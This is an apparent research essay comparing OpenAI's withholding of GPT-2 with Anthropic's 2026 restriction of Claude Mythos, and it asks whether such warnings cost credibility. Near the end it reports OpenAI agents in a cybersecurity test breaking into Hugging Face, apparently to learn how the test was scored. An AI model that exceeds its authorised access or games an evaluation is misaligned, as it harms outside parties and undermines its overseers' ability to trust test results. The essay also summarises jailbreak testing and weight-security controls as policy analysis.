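Outsiders can judge GPT-2 more easily than most withheld AI models, because OpenAI published the full model nine months after announcing it. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening for a page or more. For the best-known sample, OpenAI supplied two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story with a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who finds a valley while exploring the mountains.

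OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), estimated that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical topics, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version with 124 million. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, but it gave no probability for any of this. It called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

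### How "too dangerous to release" took hold

The next day the Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). OpenAI's announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous to release". The passages Cockburn quoted from OpenAI were milder than the headline, and Cockburn noted that the unicorn sample had reportedly taken ten attempts. WIRED ran a similar headline, *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*. Some coverage was calmer. Kahn's *This Article Is Fake News. But It’s Also The Work of AI* (2019) described a program that could generate fake news and explained why governments worried about that after the 2016 American election.

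Later articles attributed the headline's claim to OpenAI itself. When the full model came out in November, Sophos (2019) wrote that its creators had "initially deemed" it too dangerous to release, and IFLScience also attributed the description to them. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quoted the phrase as OpenAI's own declaration.

The headline summarized what OpenAI did fairly enough, but it left out the uncertainty about harm. Readers who took it to mean that harm was likely had more reason to hold it against OpenAI when none appeared in the following months.

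OpenAI was partly responsible for the coverage. It briefed a few journalists in advance, and VentureBeat was among the outlets that got to try the model.

The fullest inside account is in Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled asking people in 2018 whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern. Most were confused, and so was Cameron. Some urged OpenAI not to release the model before the American elections that November. Cameron also described the decision to withhold the model as partly symbolic. Staff wanted to start changing publication habits while it would still "seem like a big joke", so that the field would be ready when the habits mattered. Cameron had reason to defend the decision, but the account is more believable because Cameron admitted that danger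 was only part of the motive, which critics could easily use against OpenAI.

### Four releases and what OpenAI learned

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a plan of staged release, and by November it had published four sizes of the model:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility of its news stories (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
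| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, which appears in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). For each model, 200 people read a story that GPT-2 had generated from the first sentence of a real article about a North Korean ship. Nobody picked out the best stories. The difference in scores between the two largest models was small enough to be due to chance. One reader complained that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between America and North Korea, but no reader's comments suggested that a machine had written the text.

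An earlier test, which OpenAI reported in August, compared GPT-2's articles with real journalism. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found New York Times articles credible. People had selected some of the samples by hand, as a propagandist might.

OpenAI said it was releasing the largest model partly because its text was only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's. That reasoning makes sense for a single step, but a developer that compares each new model only with the previous one could arrive at a dangerous model through a series of small increases.

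A simple detector of GPT-2's text identified 88% of samples correctly for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. A better detector reached about 95%, but OpenAI thought a working system probably needed at least 99.9%. Suppose a machine wrote 1% of a million online posts, and the detector is right about 95% of both the machine-written and the human posts. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, a false alarm ratio of 84%. With 99.9% accuracy, the ratio would be 9%.

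OpenAI also watched websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. In November it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that they had written any code. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press attention had prompted much of the early discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If they were right, publicity about the danger had drawn people interested in misusing the model to it.

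This finding was weaker evidence about the full model than it may seem. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see everything, and well-resourced groups such as states are especially hard to monitor. The full model was still unpublished, and the next largest had been public for less than three months. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had already shown that misuse was possible. They trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, and it generated propaganda that mostly matched each ideology.

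### The critics' case

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit status and raising money in 2019, and some scientists resented that journalists had tried the model before they could. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its work dangerous without implying that it is an impressive advance. So critics would have had grounds for suspicion even if everyone at OpenAI had been sincere.

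Some worried that exaggeration would hurt the whole field. One researcher compared overstating AI progress to running up a credit card debt of public trust. Another complained in 2020 about "crying wolf", but was referring to talk of human-level AI after each new breakthrough, not to GPT-2 in particular.

Critics also said that withholding the model was futile because others could copy it, and they were largely right. Training a copy took roughly $25,000 to $50,000 of computing power. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to generate fake news, then published the training code and gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email. Two students at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August, and the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI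 delayed the full model for nine months, but Shevlane estimates that a malicious user could have downloaded something comparable after four to seven months.

Withholding the model even encouraged some of the copying. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany who spent about 200 hours on a copy, said OpenAI's secrecy had made the project more attractive. The Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 itself but could not get access. Google supplied free computing for both projects, and one of the Brown students believed it did so to advertise its chips.

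The same lack of access prompted the complaint about open research. OpenAI named only four research partners with access to the larger models. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, argued that keeping such models from researchers was the greater danger because nobody could prepare defences. As evidence, his team showed that its largest model could be turned into a detector that recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. But the Middlebury researchers found that Grover's detector did much worse on text from GPT-2 models that had been further trained on extremist writing, so giving researchers access did not guarantee a defence.

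### A rehearsal for stronger models

People could defend the decision without believing that GPT-2 was dangerous. In June 2019 Leahy announced that he would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him and described how people might misuse the model. Leahy took the point seriously but still leaned towards publishing. Then he spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI. The researcher thought that GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that developers needed to get used to giving one another time when somebody was worried. Leahy agreed at once and kept his copy private. It later turned out to perform much worse than GPT-2, so his decision mattered mainly as an example to others.

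Other developers also cooperated without being convinced of the danger. The Israeli company AI21 said that people were overemphasising the risk of fake news, but it held back its larger model out of respect for OpenAI's judgement. Zellers was not worried about Grover but kept the largest version off the public internet until September, partly to avoid upsetting colleagues. Cameron told Shevlane that the chip maker NVIDIA withheld a model to avoid bad press. Courtesy and concern for reputation were enough to make these developers comply as long as holding back caused them little trouble.

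Salesforce argued that scientists' voluntary restraint was an inadequate way to govern misuse, and that defenders needed access to the models. It published without contacting OpenAI's policy team.

OpenAI kept to its schedule after larger models had appeared elsewhere because it wanted to give the field a complete test case. In a 2019 comment quoted by The Decoder, the engineer Chip Huyen thought that staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. That June, Clark also presented staged release to Congress as a prototype for responsible norms.

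### Was it a false alarm?

Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm depends on whether the claim is that the model was dangerous, that text generators like it would become dangerous, or that delaying its release was worthwhile.

"False alarm" is a fair description of the claim that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and according to The Decoder, the feared harms never materialised. A state could have used GPT-2 secretly, but a flood of machine-written news and spam would have been hard to miss. Solaiman and colleagues give two good reasons why believable text was not enough to cause such a flood. GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably, and online platforms catch many campaigns by how accounts behave, such as when they post and whom they are connected to, regardless of the text. However, OpenAI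 had claimed only that serious misuse was possible, so the false alarm is weak evidence about how well it judged the odds.

GPT-2's harmless record is even weaker evidence about later text generators. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, could generate fake news articles that readers generally could not distinguish from real ones. This showed that the technology would become capable enough to deceive people, but not how much damage it would do. A later report on influence operations, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, was still exploring how people could misuse language models in the future. The concern about text generators was early, and GPT-2's record could not disprove it.

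Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of serious harm can justify a precaution with small drawbacks, so whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how large its drawbacks were. The delay gave OpenAI several months of partial protection, the credibility and detection studies, and conversations with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The burden fell mostly on researchers, who waited for access or spent time and computing power on copies. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth of free computing, although one of them said most of it was wasted and a careful team could have done the job for under $10,000.

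Withholding the model for the first few months was probably worth these drawbacks, given how little anyone knew in February. After the students published their copy in August, the remaining eleven weeks of delay gave almost no protection and were useful only as a rehearsal. Any loss of credibility is harder to estimate and could outweigh everything OpenAI gained.

### Why staged release did not become the norm

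According to The Decoder, staged release did not catch on. Developers instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, often as hosted services that customers could use without having the weights. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way from June 2020, which let it watch for misuse, vet companies that wanted to build products on the model, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. ChatGPT was also hosted, while Meta made its LLaMA models open.

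The leading laboratories restricted their strongest language models more tightly in the two years after GPT-2's supposed false alarm. In early 2020 Google withheld the weights of a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and Microsoft withheld those of a language model with 17 billion. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, and in 2021 it used staged release again for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A cry-wolf effect could explain the change if developers had stopped taking such precautions seriously after GPT-2, but then they would have published strong models more freely.

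Commercial motives fit this pattern better. A company that hosts a model to prevent copying can also charge for each use. Shevlane's interviews suggest that GPT-3's interface began as an internal research tool and soon became a product, partly because OpenAI wanted to show Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, that it could make money. Caution also played a part. Another OpenAI employee described hosted access as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Because profit and caution both favoured hosting, the choice does not show how cautious OpenAI would have been if caution had been expensive.

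Delaying the release of a model like GPT-2 had limited value because others could easily replicate it. Training GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computing, and Shevlane found that no freely available equivalent had appeared by February 2022, about two years after GPT-3 was trained. OpenAI could therefore keep control of GPT-3 for far longer than the four to seven months it had gained with GPT-2. Differences in how easily the models could be replicated, along with commercial motives, explain most of the move to hosted access without assuming any loss of trust.

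Some of the people closest to the episode also remained cautious. Clark left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Leahy, who had nearly published his copy of GPT-2, later criticised OpenAI for showing with GPT-3 how much could be gained by making models larger. He called this potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done". Both men chose to work on AI risks, so they are not typical, but being involved in a false alarm evidently did not stop them from worrying about those risks.

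Lost credibility may have mattered more among people who do not build models. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, consisting of hostile tweets, interviews, and The Decoder's recollection that the industry "rolled its eyes". None of it measures trust in OpenAI before February 2019, so it cannot show how far trust fell. Much of the hostility also began within days of the announcement, before anyone could know whether the harm would occur. Those critics were reacting to OpenAI's motives and methods. When the harm did not appear in the following months, they gained another argument, which they could use again when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in 2026.

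## Claude Mythos in 2026: the charge of crying wolf

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It was worried about hacking, because the model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). People who remembered GPT-2 could easily compare the two cases. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, were now at Anthropic.

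### The restriction and the evidence for it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model would go to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical systems, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", but like OpenAI in 2019, it gave no probability.

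The announcement also said that Anthropic eventually wanted ordinary users to have models of this class. It would first need safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous output, which it planned to test on a weaker model. Many later accounts of the decision left this out.

Anthropic was withholding a model while warning the software industry to hurry. It could withhold the model without anyone's agreement, but the warning worked only if people listened.

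*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provided the technical evidence. One test used flaws in the Firefox browser that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the attacker fully controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

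The model also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that turned up this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000. The finding most relevant to misuse is probably that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

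Outsiders could check very little of this because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the withheld documents. When it later releases a document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed in April and has not changed since. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The hashes are a good safeguard against inventing successes afterwards, but they don't show how many of the model's reports were wrong.

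### Outside tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had early access and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

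The simulated company had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network.

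AISI later gave the same simulation to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished it in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, and finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but the results do put GPT-5.5 in the same range as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned that estimate four weeks after the announcement.

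If GPT-5.5 was so close to Mythos, then Mythos was less special than the publicity implied and holding it back gained defenders less time, which strengthens the case that Anthropic exaggerated. But Anthropic's main prediction was that these abilities would soon spread, and they spread faster than it had forecast, which weakens the charge that its warning was a false alarm.

Some sceptics thought that much weaker models could already do the same work. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport cites an experiment by Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle, in which eight freely available models all found a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had advertised. A reader replied by quoting Aisle's own report. Aisle had given the models the faulty code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, and it called the results an upper bound on what they could do alone. Mythos Preview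 had started from whole programs. Most of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look, so Aisle's experiment provides little evidence about whether these models could have found the flaw unaided.

Newport's other points are stronger. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown flaws, so finding such flaws was not new. On one standard benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which looks like steady progress. Newport also cites a researcher who noted that the Firefox attack worked only with some common security features switched off. The jump from 2 exploits to 181 is still large, but the model could have done less to an ordinary user's browser than those numbers suggest.

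### The charge, and the missing error rates

David Sacks, the technology investor and White House adviser on AI, reported talk of a "boy who cried wolf". The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* takes its title from the same fable. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, wrote that this boy was also trying to sell shares in "Wolf Inc.", but noted that the wolf does come in the story.

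The charge of crying wolf covered several complaints. Most were about evidence, and few were about an earlier alarm that had proved false. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools. The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" in his first quick reaction, *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. Ten days after the announcement, he and David Lie made a more careful case in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, arguing that the public had seen "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's findings agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often the model flagged sound code.

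Anthropic partly answered them on 22 May, with results from a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | Number | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| All such ratings | 6,202 | |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real flaws of any severity | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real flaws that were in fact high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

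The false alarm ratio is 9.4% if an alarm means "this is a flaw" and 37.6% if it means "this is a serious flaw". Both are far lower than the roughly 70% for tornado warnings. The second figure suggests that the 89% agreement in April gave too favorable an impression, although the samples were different.

Anthropic's figures also leave part of Schneier's question open, because he had asked about unfiltered output. In the procedure Carlini and colleagues described in April, a second copy of the model reviews each report and discards those that seem false or trivial before any person sees them. The filtered rate is the one that matters to a volunteer who has to read the reports, but someone estimating how much skill an attacker would need might want the unfiltered rate. Schneier was still unhappy in June, when he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something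 fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

Scientific American made a neutral comparison with GPT-2, and commenters on several of these articles made the same comparison less charitably. For some people, a false alarm by OpenAI in 2019 counted against Anthropic in 2026, which is the pooling of sources described earlier. Pooling was more reasonable than usual here because the two companies had shared personnel. The developer Simon Willison also thought that calling a model too dangerous was a great way to create buzz, but in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) he judged that this restriction sounded necessary.

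### Sacks's statement

Sacks, the critic people quote most often for the cry-wolf fable, expressed doubts about Anthropic but told firms in the same statement to act on the threat at once. His doubts predated Mythos. Ingram mentions that Sacks had earlier attacked an essay by Clark about how much people should fear AI.

This is what the cost-loss rule would recommend. Suppose a bank thinks there is only a 5% chance that criminals will attack it with a model like Mythos. If urgent repairs cost $1 million and a successful attack would cost $50 million, the ratio of cost to loss is 2%. That is below 5%, so the bank should make the repairs. It should still make them if it trusted Anthropic half as much and lowered its estimate to 2.5%.

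Sacks could easily separate the warning from its source for two reasons. AISI had tested the model, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic alone, and better security is worth having whoever makes the hacking tool. His statement is therefore good evidence that distrust need not stop people from taking easy and useful precautions, such as updating a bank's software, but poor evidence about more burdensome ones. A person who believed the talk of crying wolf might well refuse to support a law that delays new models or to pay for a sealed data centre.

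### What officials, banks and software maintainers did

Most of the organisations at risk acted before the argument was settled. Scientific American reported that within about ten days German banks were consulting the authorities and outside experts, and the Bank of England had said that testing of AI risks had intensified. Anthropic briefed staff from two American agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for AI standards, according to Fortune (2026).

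These reactions do not prove that officials believed the worst claims. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two American presidents, told Scientific American that many of his colleagues saw Mythos as "pretty much more of the same". He pointed out that security chiefs and vendors have a rational incentive to stress how bad things could get. Martin agreed that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. Quiggin had said much the same about the people who recommended Y2K repairs.

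The partners' repairs are firmer evidence, because they fixed specific flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model had a better false-positive rate than human testers. Joining the project required little faith, because Anthropic gave the partners free use of the model, but they used their own engineers' time for the repairs.

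Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, really had lived through a long run of false alarms. For months people had been sending them AI-written security reports that were obviously wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, called these "AI slop" and said they had not worried him. The Decoder quoted him as saying that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched", meaning that the reports had become good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was soon spending hours a day on them.

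The maintainers' trust in AI reports recovered quickly. If false alarms reliably destroyed compliance, they would have been deleting the reports unread by then. Trust probably recovered because a maintainer can test a bug report within hours, which nobody can do with a claim that releasing a model would cause severe harm.

The maintainers struggled to keep up with the reports. By 22 May Anthropic had told them about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Schneier found the low number of patches weird. Disbelief probably doesn't explain it, since maintainers were asking for more time to write the fixes. Many of the reports were also still within the 90 days the industry normally allows before anyone makes a flaw public.

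### The public release of 9 June

Nine weeks after the restriction, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to anyone at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) carried a photo caption stating that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release".

Critics thought this settled the matter. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote that the world had not ended and that Mythos was suddenly safe enough to sell. He traced this pattern, which he called "scare, hype, release", back to GPT-2 and its developers.

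Anthropic said it had done what it promised in April. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they find one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic admitted that some of those requests were harmless. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards, only to approved defenders. A US export-control directive led to the suspension of both models later in June, but Anthropic restored them afterwards.

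The safeguards held up fairly well in testing. In more than 1,000 hours, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards on any request. But AISI had made progress towards one in a short first attempt, and Anthropic thought preventing them all was probably impossible.

So the release did not show that the April warning was false. Anthropic had warned about a model without adequate safeguards, and the public never received one. Marcus's remark that the world had not ended is also weak evidence. Only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview for most of those nine weeks, so an uneventful spring was nearly as likely if the model was dangerous as if it was harmless. A better test will come when somebody publishes an equally capable model with no safeguards.

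The critics have a better argument about the timing. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it described its own safeguards as robust enough for a general release. Anthropic may have finished its tests in between, and the May update did promise a release "in the near future", but outsiders could not tell whether it had done so or had just decided to sell. The day before the launch, Anthropic also gave Axios new research on how quickly Mythos Preview could attack newly disclosed flaws, which Axios covered in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) then reported that Mythos Preview had needed 31 minutes to write one exploit for Windows. Some cynicism was understandable from readers who saw frightening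 research on Monday and a price list on Tuesday.

The two most prominent critics were harsher in June than they had been earlier. In April, Marcus guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the danger was overstated, but he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". Schneier had called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". The release itself seems to have mattered to Marcus, and his is about the clearest case of a precaution losing someone's goodwill afterward. Schneier's June complaint was about withheld data. He wrote it before or around the time of the release and did not mention any harm that had failed to appear.

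### Did later warnings meet more belief or less?

If Mythos had used up the public's patience, the warnings that followed should have met a colder reception.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The incident showed that AI agents could break into a real company's systems. It does not confirm what Anthropic said in April about misuse, because the agents were another company's and no criminal had directed them. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit suggests that the state still took the danger seriously.

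Press opinion was divided. The AI Now Institute's September list of coverage includes one article on why a doomsday warning by a former Anthropic researcher "broke through" and another on why a decade of such warnings had failed to slow the AI race. Khlaaf was still asking for claims that people could check.

On 24 November Axios reported that staff were afraid of unreleased AI models. Outsiders could not test those models, so they could only decide whether to trust the staff. A joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December made part of this easier to judge. The companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and kept their methods secret.

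On its face, the statement required more trust than the claims about Mythos had, since the public got no examples, counts or hashes. Officials still took it seriously. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

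This is evidence against a general collapse of credibility, at least among the officials and investors whose reactions are visible. It is weaker evidence on whether Mythos did *some* damage. The companies had told the US government first, and the British agency could vouch for the finding, so people could believe the result without trusting either developer. Two rivals were making the same claim, which makes a marketing stunt less likely. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and a modest claim is easier to accept. A fair comparison would need the same kind of warning, with the same checks, before and after Mythos, and there has been no such pair.

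### Distrust of conduct and motive

Anthropic lost trust in 2026, but the loss may have had little to do with false alarms. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. They published the statement as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

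That is close to the opposite of crying wolf, since the charge is that Anthropic is helping to create the danger it warns about. Many of the safety researchers who signed think the danger is real, and they complain that Anthropic does not behave as though it believes its own warnings. But the signers also included accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, so it is impossible to tell from the signatures how many people objected to too little caution and how many to too much talk of danger.

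The timing of the complaints about Mythos also suggests that critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. Schneier called the launch a PR play almost immediately, and critics had made most of the points about missing data by 17 April, whereas distrust caused by an unfulfilled warning should have grown as months passed without the harm. The complaints about GPT-2 came early too. In his June essay, Marcus mentions the quiet two months, but he is angrier about Anthropic's rising valuation and about its competing to build the most capable models after saying it would not.

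Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is hard to separate completely from the memory of past false alarms, because people who remember GPT-2 are quicker to suspect a sales pitch, and those who already suspect one can easily cite GPT-2 as an example. Still, a stock listing and a broken commitment would have reduced trust in Anthropic even if nobody had ever withheld a model.

The distrustful critics' demands matter more for later protection than their anger. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, compulsory disclosure of performance figures and paid access for outside researchers. Marcus wanted government oversight of what companies can release, together with an international agency and a treaty. He argued for this in April because nobody could tell Anthropic's real concerns from its marketing. All three wanted stronger rules from someone else because they doubted the company. Newport was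 closer to the villagers in the fable. He advised discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until somebody has verified them, though even he would presumably have listened to the British agency in December.

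## Security rules for model weights: whose support could wear out?

Security rules for model weights depend mainly on three groups other than the critics of Mythos: the employees who work under the rules, the executives who pay for them, and the governments that can add rules of their own. Each group could lose patience for different reasons, and a false alarm is only one of them.

### Staff

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval on the spot. The permission expires automatically. Company devices block software not on an approved list, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews. Anthropic described these rules in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections.

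Suppose 200 employees each make two such requests a week, and each request takes someone 15 minutes to handle. That is 100 hours a week, or about two and a half full-time jobs. If one request in 100,000 came from a thief, the approvers would see one from a thief about every five years. The check might be well worth having, but it would seem to the people doing it that it never caught anyone.

Web browsers have put ordinary people in a similar position for years. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) studied the warning a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. The cause may be an attack, but often it is harmless. In a laboratory experiment, 100 people each saw either an existing warning from one of three browsers or one of two new designs. The new designs worked better, but many people still ignored them. Sunshine and colleagues recommended that browsers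 block dangerous connections outright and stop showing warnings in harmless cases. Their experiment did not control how many harmless warnings each person had seen before, so it cannot show that false alarms caused people to ignore the warnings.

Data from real use were more encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and Chrome users past about a quarter. When the warning was about a site's identity, Firefox users continued a third of the time and Chrome users 70% of the time. The two browsers' users may have differed somewhat, but a gap that large suggests that a warning's design matters a great deal, whatever people remember of earlier warnings.

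People can also stop noticing a warning they still trust. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about what each app could access. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't improve its track record, so much of the decline must have come from fading attention rather than distrust.

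Support may also wear out because security rules take effort to follow. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the trouble of complying against the benefit, and will put up with only so much trouble in total. If that is right, a pointless rule can reduce compliance with a valuable one by using up some of the trouble employees will tolerate. In *Security Fatigue* (2016), Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on interviews with 40 ordinary computer users. More than half expressed weariness with security, although the interviewers had not set out to ask about it. Both studies rely on what small groups of people said, and neither measured how much any particular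 rule reduced people's willingness to comply with others.

A researcher at an AI company cannot click past a rule that requires a second person's approval, but the second person can approve the request without reading it, and the researcher can ask for an exemption. In a 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" as remaining work. This is weak evidence of fatigue, since any company that introduces more than 100 controls will need some exceptions at first, and Anthropic did not report how many there were or how long approvals took. It did report that the new code reviews had not significantly slowed engineers down, partly because its model Claude helped with the routine ones.

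Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the fullest account of how such rules worked in practice. Karnofsky led the rewriting of the Anthropic policy that requires these protections, but was giving personal views. Staff disagreed about what the security standard was for. Some thought it should stop even a technically sophisticated colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others expected less of it. Karnofsky also warned that people who must carry out a safeguard they find unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and neglect its spirit, but did not report that this had happened.

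The research gives good reason to expect staff support to weaken somewhat, but not necessarily because of false alarms. An engineer who believes that spies want the weights can still tire of asking for approval ten times a week. Support lost this way may be easier to regain than credibility. If a company removes a useless step, its staff get the time back immediately, whereas distrust might last for years. None of these studies involved AI researchers, who may tolerate security rules more than most employees because they understand what a thief could do with the weights, or less because speed matters so much in their work.

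### Executives

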